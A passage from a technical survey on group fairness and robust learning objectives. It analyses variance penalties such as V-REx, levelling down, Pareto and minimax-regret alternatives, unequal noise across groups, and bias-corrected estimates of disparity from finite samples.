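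The charge applies only partly to V-REx. Its objective includes the average risk across all groups, so making one group worse off always increases that term. In the cancer example, by contrast, the developers equalize one quantity and maximize another. But a developer who keeps raising β until the gap between groups disappears is applying strict egalitarianism. The variance V also doesn't show which groups gained or lost, so anyone using it needs to report each group's risk before and after the penalty is applied.

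Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints instead. Developers set a minimum that every group must reach, such as a share of cancers detected, and don't lower the rate for any group that exceeds it. Raising a group's detection rate usually means more false alarms for that group, but more of its cancers are also detected.

### One-sided penalties

Since V also penalizes a group for doing unusually well, an obvious repair is to penalize only risks above the average. Malekmohammadi and Yu do this with the semi-variance,

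V₊ = (1/m) Σ max(R_e − R̄, 0)²

They report that it improved fairness and average performance in experiments on image and language data. They also say that, unlike the variance, it does not hold back clients that are doing well.

This last claim is too strong. With two groups, only the worse-off one contributes to the sum, so V₊ is half of V. The semi-variance with a weight of 2β therefore gives the same model as V-REx with a weight of β. In the two-group example, the semi-variance starts to level down at a weight of 10 instead of 5.

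With more groups the two penalties differ, but the problem remains. Making a below-average group worse raises the average, which shrinks the excess of every group above it. If A is the mean of max(R_e − R̄, 0) over all the groups, each below-average group has the weight

(1/m)(1 − 2βA)

For risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, A is 0.1, so the two groups with lower risk have negative weights when β exceeds 5. The improvement over V-REx is that the lowest-risk group's weight is no lower than that of any other group with below-average risk.

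If the penalty applies only to risk above a fixed level c that does not depend on the other groups, lowering a group's risk can never raise the penalty. Minimum rate constraints work this way. Their aim is to help people below a certain level rather than to make groups equal, and someone has to choose that level.

### Limiting the loss in average risk

Another repair keeps the variance but limits how much equality can raise the average loss. In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) propose VFair, which minimizes the standard deviation of the losses on individual examples among models whose average loss is close to the lowest achievable. Developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, because if everyone has nearly the same loss, the groups' average losses are nearly equal too.

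The ceiling is essential, because a useless model that predicts 0.5 for every yes-or-no outcome has the same squared error, 0.25, on every example.

During training, VFair adds λ times the gradient of the average loss to the gradient of the standard deviation. An example's weight is then λ plus the number of standard deviations by which its loss exceeds the average. This weight could be negative for examples with very low losses, as in V-REx, so VFair keeps λ at least as large as the average loss divided by the standard deviation. It also raises λ when the two gradients conflict, so that the average loss keeps falling.

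How much this can achieve depends on whether several models are nearly tied for the lowest average. In the two-group example, only t = 0.5 has the lowest average risk, so a strict ceiling would leave the gap at 1.2. But a small change in t near the minimum raises the average only slightly. If we apply the same idea to the group risks and let the average rise from 0.95 to 0.96, t can go up to 0.6 and the gap falls to 1.0.

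In regression experiments on COMPAS, VFair cut the largest gap between groups from 0.025 to 0.009, while the average squared error stayed at 0.23. On a law school dataset, the gap fell only from 0.073 to 0.066. A worst-case method nearly eliminated the gap on the same data by predicting about 0.5 for everyone, but this almost doubled the average error, from 0.129 to 0.249, and raised even the worst-off group's error from 0.198 to 0.250.

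VFair made little difference to accuracy gaps in classification, because a change in the loss affects accuracy only if it moves a prediction across the decision threshold. VFair is also "harmless" only on average, so a better-off group can still lose if another gains about as much.

### Minimax Pareto fairness

We can rule out levelling down directly by excluding every model that is Pareto dominated. One model Pareto dominates another if it gives no group a higher risk and at least one group a lower risk. Models that no other model dominates are Pareto optimal, and together they form the Pareto front. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats fair learning as a bargaining problem, uses the same definitions.

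In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) say that models on the front do "no unnecessary harm", and they choose the one with the lowest worst-group risk. In the two-group example, the front runs from t = 0 to t = 1, so they would choose t = 1. The equal-risk model, at t = 1.1, is not on the front.

Minimax Pareto fairness usually gives the same model as group DRO, but it also breaks ties. If the model could recognize the groups in the example, it could give them risks of 0.1 and 1.3. Group DRO ranks this equal to risks of 1.3 and 1.3 because the worst-group risk is the same, while minimax Pareto fairness chooses 0.1 and 1.3. Parfit found the same ambiguity in Rawls, whose text supports three different answers on whether to benefit the better-off when the worst-off can't gain. He concludes that Rawls's arguments favour giving the benefit, as minimax Pareto fairness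 does.

Martinez and colleagues prove that no group does better under an equal-risk model than under the minimax Pareto model. The shared risk of an equal-risk model is also its worst-group risk, so it can't be lower than the lowest achievable worst-group risk. Under the minimax model, no group's risk is higher than that. If the law or a policymaker requires equality, Martinez and colleagues suggest starting from the minimax model and adding errors for the better-off groups. The result is at least as good for every group as any other equal-risk model of the same kind.

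If the risks are convex, training on a weighted average of them with positive weights can reach essentially the whole front, although its ends may need a weight of zero, as t = 1 does here. So V-REx's model is on the front if the risks are convex and its final weights are all positive. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019), an earlier version of the idea, chooses the model on the front with the smallest gap. With two groups, this is also the minimax model. With three, it can have a higher worst-group risk than the minimax model and still be on the front, because the third group's risk is lower.

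### When equality has a price

If the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in every group, and the model is flexible enough, one model is best for all of them. Martinez and colleagues prove this for two common losses. The Pareto front is then a single point, so raising one group's risk cannot lower another's. If the groups have equal risks at that point, equality doesn't increase average risk. If they don't, equality requires levelling down, which raises some groups' risks without lowering any others.

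The earlier example of a lender, with error rates of 18% in group A and 38% in group B, is such a case. No rule based on the score does better in either group. Half of the low scorers would repay, so the lender is wrong about half of them whatever it predicts. If it can't see who belongs to which group, it can equalize the error rates only by being wrong about half of the high scorers too. Both error rates are then 50%, so equalizing them removes all the benefit of using the score.

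In other cases, the groups' interests conflict. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, divide these cases into two types. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best model, and group-skewed if one group has the higher error even under its own best model.

They also define a fairness-accuracy frontier, which contains every model that can't be improved in accuracy for both groups and in equality at once. With balanced inputs, this is the Pareto front. Moving along it towards equality always helps the worse-off group, so fairness never justifies a change that raises both errors. With skewed inputs, the frontier also includes models with higher errors for both groups but a smaller gap between them. Someone who cares enough about equality might choose one of these.

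The two-group example is skewed because group 2 has a higher risk than group 1 even at t = 1, the best prediction for group 2 (1.3 against 1.1). If the noise in group 2 were 0.3 instead of 1.3, its risk at t = 1 would be 0.3 and the example would be balanced. The two groups would then have equal risks of 0.46 at t = 0.6. ERM would have an average risk of 0.45, so full equality would raise the average risk by 0.01 instead of 0.36, and it would lower group 2's risk. V-REx would give both groups positive weights at every β, and ordinary training with a weight of 0.6 on group 2 would produce the same equal-risk model.

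Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study linear models with squared error, where both groups must share one model. They find that the frontier is balanced unless the groups differ too much in how noisy their outcomes are. So seeking equal risk does not always lead to levelling down, at least in this setting. Developers can check whether their frontier is balanced by training the best model for each group and comparing the two groups' risks under each model. With limited data the result of this check is uncertain, and *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) develops statistical methods for handling that uncertainty.

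Even when two groups count equally in the average, equalizing their error rates can raise the average error substantially. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, analyse a classifier that separates two groups by a threshold on a single number, which has a mean of −1 in the first group and 1 in the second and varies more in the second. If the standard deviations are 1 and 5, their formulas give error rates of about 4% and 48% at the most accurate threshold. At the threshold with equal errors, both are 37%. The second group's error falls by 11 percentage points, but the first group's rises by 33, so the average rises from 26% to 37%. The new threshold is also closer to where most of the first group's cases lie, so small changes to the input can more easily reverse a prediction.

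Liang and colleagues show that if the model can use group membership, each group can have its own lowest possible error. The worse-off group has that error everywhere on the frontier, so the only way to reduce the gap is to raise the better-off group's error. In the two-group example, equality would mean raising group 1's risk from 0.1 to 1.3. Fallah and colleagues note that using group membership may not be legal. In the United States, for example, lenders may not base decisions on race or sex, and this is commonly interpreted to mean that they may not use different models for different groups either.

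## When some groups are harder to predict than others

In the two-group example, the lowest possible risk is 0.1 in group 1 and 1.3 in group 2, because outcomes vary more in group 2. V-REx penalizes this difference like any other, although a model can remove it only by making worse predictions for group 1 than it could.

### Noise and excess risk

Let R*_e be the lowest risk that any predictor using the available inputs can achieve in group e. This is the group's irreducible noise. The rest of the group's risk is its excess risk:

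R_e = R*_e + excess risk

The noise does not depend on the model. In ERM it only adds a constant to the average risk, so it has no effect on which model is best. It does affect the variance penalty. With two groups,

V = (difference in noise + difference in excess risk)²/4

so V is zero when the two differences cancel. If the noise differs, equal risk therefore requires unequal excess risk, and at least one group must get worse predictions than it could have. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, prove a version of this result.

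In the two-group example, the excess risks are t² in group 1 and (1 − t)² in group 2. ERM, at t = 0.5, gives both groups an excess of 0.25, so the gap of 1.2 between their risks comes entirely from noise. At the equal-risk solution, t = 1.1, the excess is 1.21 in group 1 and 0.01 in group 2.

V-REx can't avoid this because it uses only each group's total risk. A risk of 1.3 might come from an excellent prediction of a noisy outcome or a poor prediction of an easy one, and V-REx gives the group the same weight in training either way. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges this weakness. Its theorems about causes assume that the outcome is equally hard to predict in every group, which rules the problem out.

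### A model with one cause and one effect

The paper uses a small linear model to show what happens without that assumption. X_1 causes the outcome Y, and Y causes X_2. With all coefficients set to 1,

X_1 = N_1

Y = X_1 + N_Y

X_2 = Y + N_2

The three noise terms are independent, with means of zero and variances σ_1², σ_Y² and σ_2². The model predicts aX_1 + bX_2, and its error is

aX_1 + bX_2 − Y = (a + b − 1)N_1 + (b − 1)N_Y + bN_2

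With squared error as the loss, the products of different noise terms average to zero, so the risk is

R = (a + b − 1)²σ_1² + (1 − b)²σ_Y² + b²σ_2²

With a very large β, V-REx selects the lowest-risk predictor among those with equal risks. Which one this is depends on what varies between environments:

- If only σ_2² varies, equal risk requires b = 0. The risk is then lowest at a = 1, which is the causal predictor.
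- If only σ_Y² varies, equal risk requires b = 1. The risk is then lowest at a = 0, so the model predicts Y from its effect, X_2, and ignores its cause. The error is just N_2, however noisy Y is.
- If only σ_1² varies, equal risk requires a + b = 1. The ERM solution already meets this condition, so the penalty changes nothing.

In the table, the variance that changes is 0.5 in one training environment and 1.5 in the other. The remaining variances are 1. In the new environment, σ_2² is 9 and the others are 1.

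| Prediction | Training risks if σ_2² varies | Training risks if σ_Y² varies | Risk in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: average of X_1 and X_2 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 2.5 |
| X_1 alone | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 |
| X_2 alone | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 9 |

V-REx raises average training risk by the same amount whether σ_2² or σ_Y² varies. The resulting predictor still works when X_2 becomes unreliable if σ_2² varied in training, but it does much worse than ERM in the new environment if σ_Y² varied. In the σ_Y² case, the effect grows gradually with β, and at β = 100 the weight on X_2 is 0.78, compared with 0.5 under ERM.

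### The simulations

Krueger and colleagues tested this on a larger version of the model, taken from Arjovsky and colleagues, with ten causes, ten effects and three training environments. The table shows the average squared error in the estimated weights when there are no hidden common causes and the predictor takes the causes and effects directly as inputs. The correct weight on every effect is zero.

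| | Noise in effects varies: causes | Noise in effects varies: effects | Noise in Y varies: causes | Noise in Y varies: effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| REx | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.039 | 19.2 |
| REx with baseline | 0.82 | 1.42 | 0.77 | 1.04 |

(The description by Arjovsky and colleagues swaps the labels of the two settings. The table follows Krueger and colleagues, whose labels fit the theory.)

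Both methods find nearly the right weights when the noise in the effects of Y varies. When the noise in Y itself varies, REx relies heavily on the effects. If Y affects X_2 with coefficient w, equal risk requires a weight of 1/w on X_2, so the weight is large when w is small, and the error can be as large as 19.2. IRM does much better because the best prediction from the causes is the same however noisy Y is.

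REx also failed when the model received only mixtures of the causes and effects. In that setting, with varying noise in Y, its error on the causal weights was 7.8, compared with 0.04 for IRM.

Krueger and colleagues don't consider it very restrictive to assume that the process producing Y is the same in every environment. That may be reasonable for some physical systems, but it is harder to accept for groups of people, because incomes or illnesses may vary more in one group than in another.

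### Why subtracting the variance of Y did not work

The last row of the table shows an attempted fix. Krueger and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the variance of Y in each environment, from that environment's risk before computing the penalty. The result is the negative of the variance that the model explains, so the penalty favours models that explain the same amount of variance in every environment.

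In the small model, the variance of Y is σ_1² + σ_Y². X_1 perfectly predicts the σ_1² part, so only σ_Y² is noise. If only σ_Y² varies across groups, subtracting the baseline removes the difference in noise, and V-REx selects the causal predictor.

The baseline fails if σ_1² also varies. In the opening example of Arjovsky and colleagues, where the causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20, the variances of Y are 20 and 40 because σ_1² doubles along with σ_Y². Subtracting these variances from the risks gives −10 and −20, so the gap is still 10 and V is still 25. A model that always predicts zero has a risk equal to the variance of Y, so its adjusted risk is zero in both environments and its penalty is zero.

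The baseline can also make V-REx fail where it would otherwise find the causal predictor. Suppose σ_1² and σ_2² are equal within each environment but vary across environments, while σ_Y² is constant. Without the baseline, equal risk requires (a + b − 1)² + b² = 0, which only the causal predictor satisfies. Adding the baseline changes the required sum to 1, and the lowest-risk predictor that meets this condition uses X_2 alone. The simulations extend the opening example, so this probably explains why the baseline did so much harm when the noise in the effects varied.

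*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with maximizing the explained variance in the worst group. Suppose the outcome is 2X in one group and always 0 in the other. No model can explain any variance in the second group, so this objective selects a prediction of zero for everyone.

### Objectives based on excess risk

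It is better to compare each group's risk with the lowest risk achievable in that group. The difference is the group's excess risk. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) minimize the largest excess risk, which they call regret, instead of the largest risk. In their example, the outcome is always 0.1 in group 1, while in group 2 it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The loss is squared error, and the model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone. Each group's excess risk is therefore its risk minus the risk of whichever of these two predictions is better for that group.

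| Prediction | Risk in group 1 | Risk in group 2 | Excess in group 1 | Excess in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group DRO selects 0.6 because the worst-group risk is slightly lower there, and V-REx also selects 0.6 once β exceeds about 5.8. This choice raises group 1's risk by 0.21 and lowers group 2's by only 0.03. Minimax regret selects 0.3.

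Mo and colleagues show that in linear regression, group DRO can select the best model for the noisiest group, however badly that model performs on the others. In the two-group example, it does so by selecting t = 1. Minimax regret selects t = 0.5, where the two groups have equal excess risk. With more groups, minimax regret usually equalizes excess risk only among the groups where it is highest.

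V-REx could penalize the variance of the excess risks. *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (2020) takes a related approach. It trains one predictor with an environment's data and another without it, tests both on that environment, and computes the difference between their losses. It then penalizes the sum of these differences across environments instead of their variance. Noise in the outcome affects both losses, so it largely cancels in the difference.

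Excess risk has its own failures. Agarwal and Zhang give an example much like this one, with three models and two groups:

| Model | Risk in group 1 | Risk in group 2 | Excess in group 1 | Excess in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

Minimax regret selects B, whose excess risks are exactly equal. But C is much better for group 2 and only 0.01 worse for group 1, and Agarwal and Zhang think C is arguably the right choice. Equalizing excess risk can therefore also come close to levelling down.

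Using excess risk also doesn't help V-REx find causes. In the linear model with varying σ_Y², the predictor with the lowest risk in each environment uses both X_1 and X_2. Equalizing the excess over that risk gives X_2 a weight of about 0.48, almost the same weight as ERM gives it. V-REx would recover the causal predictor only if the baseline were the noise that remains after predicting Y from its causes alone, and computing that baseline requires already knowing the causes.

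### Does unequal noise excuse unequal risk?

On one view, if a model predicts as well as possible for both groups, neither gets worse predictions than necessary, and the remaining gap in risk comes from the outcomes themselves. Equalizing risk would then mean deliberately making predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict. Chen and colleagues consider this unjustifiable in some clinical tasks, such as scoring how severely ill patients are, where some methods would achieve equality by randomizing predictions.

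An example in *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) shows how much a fairness constraint can raise average error when noise is unequal across groups. It compares two sources of data with the same total noise, spread evenly across groups in one and concentrated in a single group in the other. Without a fairness constraint, the lowest achievable average error is the same for both. But if decisions must satisfy equalized odds, the only rules allowed for the source with concentrated noise are those that ignore the data.

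The opposing view is that noise is irreducible only for the inputs someone chose to collect. Chen and colleagues describe noise as the effect of unobserved variables, so measuring some of them can reduce it. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups.

Suppose Y depends entirely on Z, which has a variance of 1 in both groups. The records contain Z plus an independent error with a variance of 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B. If everything is normally distributed, the lowest achievable risks are 0.2 and 0.5. The best model for each group has no excess risk, so a test of excess risk would not reveal a problem. But the groups are equally predictable from Z and differ only in the quality of their records. Averaging four independent measurements for each person in group B would reduce the error variance to 0.25 and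 the risk to 0.2.

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) studies gaps in loss between groups that arise when inputs contain errors. In its linear setting, neither more data of the same kind nor a separate classifier for each group removes these gaps. The paper suggests repeating measurements to estimate the errors and correct for them.

The measurement argument is a good reason to object to unequal risk, but it doesn't support using V-REx to remove it. With the existing records, no penalty can reduce group B's risk below 0.5, so V-REx can only narrow the gap by raising group A's risk from 0.2 towards 0.5. Better records would help group B without harming anyone. Some noise would remain even with excellent records, for example when the outcome depends on accidents after the prediction.

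### More people or better measurements

The right remedy depends on the source of the gap. Chen and colleagues split excess risk into bias, which arises when the type of model can't fit a group well, and variance, which arises when predictions depend too much on the particular training sample. A more flexible model can reduce bias, and training on more people can reduce variance. Reducing noise requires new or better variables.

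A gap in error between groups that seems to come from noise may disappear with more data. In one study, a model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews had a squared error of 0.22 for male authors and 0.36 for female authors. The results suggested that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might close the gap completely. On the Adult income dataset, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%.

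Men's incomes also appear noisier in that dataset, and the model made more errors about men overall. But it wrongly classified 45% of high-earning women as low earners, compared with 39% of high-earning men. V-REx with zero-one loss would give men more weight, since their risk is higher, and could make predictions for women worse.

Chen and colleagues look for subgroups with unusually large gaps in error rates to decide which new variables to collect. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the false negative rate was 41% for women and 16% for men. In other jobs, the rates were 54% and 46%. They suggest that the available variables may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories could help. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic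 groups, so it would be sensible to start by collecting more information about these patients.

When only a limited number of new samples can be collected, taking them all from the worse-served group isn't always best. For linear models shared by two groups, Fallah and colleagues find that the best division depends partly on how noisy each group's outcomes are and how much weight the planner gives each group. If the relation between inputs and outcomes differs greatly between the groups and the input distribution is unknown, the samples should be closer to equal in size.

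### Why excess risk is hard to estimate

To estimate a model's excess risk, we need both its risk and the lowest risk that any predictor could achieve, including predictors nobody has tried. Chen and colleagues note that without further assumptions about the data, we have no guarantee of how quickly an estimate of this lowest risk, the noise, will approach the true value.

The paper's own estimates for the Adult dataset show how uncertain noise estimates can be. Two methods gave ranges for men that don't overlap, 0.10 to 0.19 and 0.001 to 0.040. Both gave men a higher upper bound than women, but the size of the difference varied widely. Extrapolating the error to an unlimited training set doesn't isolate the noise either, because the limit also includes any bias that more data can't remove.

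A more practical baseline is the best model of a given type, such as the best linear model. Agarwal and Zhang define regret this way, as do Mo and colleagues. We can estimate this baseline by training a separate model for each group, but the estimate is unreliable for small groups. If a correct linear model with 20 coefficients is fitted to 100 people, its average squared error on those people is expected to be 20% below the noise variance. On new people with normally distributed inputs, it is expected to be about 25% above. Using the first error as the baseline overstates a shared model's excess risk, while using the second understates it. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that separate classifiers had higher error rates for both groups than a shared one, so the shared model would have negative excess risk if those classifiers were the baseline.

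The guarantees that Mo and colleagues prove for minimax regret also depend on the size of the smallest group. But with enough data, regret relative to a fixed type of model can be easier to control than worst-group risk. For squared error and a convex class of models, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the estimation error in worst-case regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. The corresponding error for worst-case risk can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n. However, *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that minimizing regret can become NP-hard when general constraints limit which mixtures of the training sources are possible.

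Some comparisons don't require an estimate of the noise. If two models use the same inputs, the noise in each group is the same for both. So under squared error, if the gap in risk between the groups changes when we switch from one model to the other, that change comes entirely from excess risk.

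## Estimating the penalty from finite samples

V-REx requires each group's true risk, though not the lowest risk achievable in that group, and a sample gives only an estimate of the true risk. The plug-in estimate of V uses the sample risks in place of the true ones. This estimate is too high on average for a model fixed in advance, but it can be close to zero for a model that has memorized its training data, even if the true risks are far apart.

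### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Let r_e be the average loss in a sample of n_e people from group e, and let s_e² be the variance of individual losses in that group. If the model is fixed, r_e has a mean of R_e and a variance of s_e²/n_e. The expectation of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, so

E[r_e²] = R_e² + s_e²/n_e

The average of the sample risks, r̄, has a mean of R̄. If the samples are independent, its variance is (1/m²) Σ s_e²/n_e. The plug-in estimate is (1/m) Σ r_e² − r̄², so its expectation is

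V + ((m − 1)/m²) Σ s_e²/n_e

The second term is the bias. It is positive whenever losses vary within any group, and it shrinks as the samples grow.

Suppose ten groups of 50 people each have a true error rate of 0.2, so the true V is zero. Under zero-one loss, s_e² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so each sample error rate has a variance of 0.16/50 = 0.0032. The expected plug-in estimate is 0.09 × 10 × 0.0032 = 0.00288. Its square root is 0.054, so the groups' error rates appear to have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The best and worst groups would typically appear about 17 points apart.

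Small groups cause most of the bias. If nine groups have 1,000 people each, the tenth has 10, and all ten have the same error rate, the tenth group accounts for 92% of the bias.

The bias can also be larger than the variance V-REx is supposed to detect. In the earlier example with shape and colour as clues, the ERM model's risks differ by only 0.011, so V is 0.00003. With fewer than about 2,400 examples from each environment, sampling noise adds more than 0.00003 to the expected plug-in estimate.

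### What small minibatches do to training

Neural networks usually train on minibatches, which are small random samples of the data. If each minibatch has b examples per group and the penalty is the plug-in estimate, the average training step follows the gradient of

R̄ + βV + β((m − 1)/m²) Σ s_e²/b

The last term would not affect training if it were constant. But s_e² depends on the model, so training also reduces the variance of losses within groups, which is unrelated to whether the groups have equal risk.

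Here is a case where that does damage. In each of two groups, a clue points to the correct yes-or-no outcome 90% of the time. The model gives a probability p to the outcome that the clue points to, and its loss is (1 − p)² if the clue is right and p² if it is wrong. The groups are identical, so V is zero for every p, and the best p is 0.9. But the variance of losses within each group is 0.09(2p − 1)², which is zero only at p = 0.5, where the model ignores the clue. Minimizing the expected minibatch objective gives

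p = (1.8 + c)/(2 + 2c), where c = 0.18β/b

| Examples per group in a minibatch | p at β = 100 | p at β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The groups' risks are already equal, but a large penalty weight β with small minibatches still makes the model almost useless. Only the ratio of β to the minibatch size b matters here, so multiplying β by ten requires minibatches ten times as large to keep p the same.

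VFair, the method of Wang and colleagues, is designed to penalize the spread of individual losses while also limiting the average loss. Small minibatches add a similar but unintended penalty to V-REx, where only the R̄ term discourages a high average loss.

### An unbiased estimate from two half-batches

The bias arises because squaring a noisy deviation also squares its noise. We can avoid this by splitting each group's batch into two halves with no examples in common. Let r_e and r′_e be the group's average losses in the two halves, and let r̄ and r̄′ be the averages over groups. The estimate is

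(1/m) Σ (r_e − r̄)(r′_e − r̄′)

The two deviations are independent, so the expectation of their product is the product of their expectations, (R_e − R̄)². Averaging these over groups gives exactly V, so we don't need to know s_e².

The estimate can be negative, although V can't. If two groups have sample risks of 0.1 and 0.3 in the first half and 0.3 and 0.2 in the second, each group's deviation from the mean changes sign between halves, and the estimate is −0.005. This isn't a problem in training, where errors average out over many steps. Replacing negative estimates with zero would bring back an upward bias.

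The price is more noise. For the ten groups of 50, the half-batch estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0019, compared with about 0.0014 for the plug-in estimate. We can recover most of the lost precision by averaging the half-batch estimate over all possible splits. This gives the same result as computing the plug-in estimate from the whole batch and subtracting

((m − 1)/m²) Σ ŝ_e²/n_e

where ŝ_e² is the usual sample variance of the losses in group e, with n_e − 1 in the denominator.

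IRMv1 has the same problem because it squares an estimated gradient. If the gradients of individual examples in environment e have variance v_e, the expected square is g_e² + v_e/n_e. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same kind of fix, multiplying gradients from two independent minibatches. Their sample code shuffles the data, then computes one gradient from every second example and the other from the rest. For V-REx, each half must include every group, because each half is used to compute the groups' deviations from the average risk.

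### Auditing many groups

The same bias affects audits of finished models. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six measures of disparity between groups, including the variance and the gap between the best and worst groups. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people.

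An auditor who compares a model's performance across 15 age groups and 40 languages could therefore conclude that performance varies more by language than by age, even if the true disparities are the same. Developers might then give up accuracy to remove a disparity that doesn't exist, and overestimate how much accuracy they must lose to equalize performance.

For the variance, Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the bias, a correction the statistician William Cochran introduced in 1954 for combining the results of different experiments. They divide by m − 1 instead of m when computing the variance, so the bias is (1/m) Σ s_e²/n_e, or 0.0032 in the example with ten groups of 50.

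Getting an interval around the corrected estimate is harder than it looks. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples, with replacement, from the original data and recomputes the estimate each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. But the original sample is already noisy, and resampling adds a second layer of noise. If a group's true error rate is μ, its error rate in a resample has a variance of

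2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

This is almost twice the variance in the original sample, so the ordinary correction removes only about half the bias. The "double-corrected" estimate subtracts the full bias from each resample.

Lum and colleagues tested the intervals on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. The model's performance was either 0.8 in every group or evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations.

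| Group sizes | True performance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. The double-corrected intervals contained it somewhat more than 95% of the time in that case and close to 95% of the time otherwise.

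They then trained a classifier on the Adult income dataset and audited it by race and by age. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test set and the oldest age group only 0.1%, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals for the variance of true positive rates excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

This doesn't show that the true positive rates are equal, because with so few people in some groups, a large disparity could also produce an interval that includes zero. To find out, an auditor would need more data from the small groups. Leaving those groups out would reduce the bias, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalize them.

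### A disparity that no sample can measure

Khani and colleagues prove that the largest gap between any group's risk and the population's risk cannot be estimated reliably from any finite sample if every possible group counts equally, however small it is. The result holds for any loss between 0 and 1, provided the model can have a loss of exactly 0 on some cases and exactly 1 on others.

For example, if everyone in a population has a loss of 0, the largest gap is 0. If the loss is instead 1 for one person in a million, those people form a group whose risk is almost 1 above the average, but a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of them. No calculation on a sample that misses them can tell the two populations apart. For any sample size, a group can be small enough that the sample will probably miss it.

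The impossibility disappears if small groups count for less. When a group's weight is its share of the population raised to a power k between 0 and 1 (k = 1 included), the plug-in estimate converges to the true value. To get within ε with high probability, a sample size proportional to

1/ε^(2 + 2/k)

is enough. At k = 1, halving the error requires up to 16 times as many people by this bound. At k = 1/2, the weight that relates the gap to the variance of individual losses, it requires up to 64 times as many. The computation is fast because only groups made up of the people with the highest losses, or of those with the lowest, can have the largest weighted gap. It is enough to sort people by loss and check each cut-off.

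V-REx avoids the impossibility result because it compares a fixed list of groups, each with its own sample. But much of the difficulty returns when the list is long and each sample is small. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 people would give each combination about ten. Even if the true error rate were 0.2 in every group, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

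### Few people and few groups

Having few people in each group is a different problem from having few groups. If men and women are the only groups of interest, V is exactly the quantity we want, and for a fixed model we need only larger samples from each group to estimate it accurately.

If the groups are three hospitals chosen from hundreds, V is only an estimate of how much the risk varies across all hospitals, even with unlimited patients from each. Let σ² be the variance of the risk across all hospitals. With m hospitals chosen at random, the expected value of V is ((m − 1)/m)σ², so with three hospitals V is a third too low on average. If the risks are normally distributed, there is also about a one in seven chance that V for three hospitals is less than a tenth of σ².

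Having few patients per hospital biases the plug-in estimate upward, and having few hospitals biases it downward as an estimate of σ². These biases don't reliably cancel, because the first depends on how much losses vary within hospitals and the second on how much risks vary between them.

### Choosing the weight from the number of environments

Xie and colleagues treat the training environments as random draws and use this assumption to choose λ in their standard-deviation objective, R̄ + λ√V, which they call risk variance penalization (RVP). They also assume unlimited data in each environment.

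Let μ be the expected risk in a new environment. By the central limit theorem, √m(R̄ − μ)/√V is approximately normal with variance 1 when there are many environments. The probability that μ is at most R̄ + λ√V is then about Φ(λ√m), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a confidence level of 1 − γ, this gives

λ = Φ⁻¹(1 − γ)/√m

At 97.5% confidence, the numerator is 1.96. With three training environments, λ is 1.13.

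The rule gives λ a clear meaning, which β lacks, but the normal approximation is poor with only three environments. If the risks are normally distributed, a λ of 1.13 gives about 87% confidence instead of 97.5%, which would require a λ of about 3. The guarantee also holds only for a model chosen in advance, whereas training chooses the model to make the objective low.

A more basic problem for fairness is that the rule shrinks λ as the number of groups grows, because more groups make the average risk more certain. This makes sense for bounding the average risk in new environments, but someone who wants equal risk has no reason to care less about it when there are more groups. At 97.5% confidence, λ is also above 1/√(m − 1) for any number of groups, so the objective can still improve when a group's risk rises.

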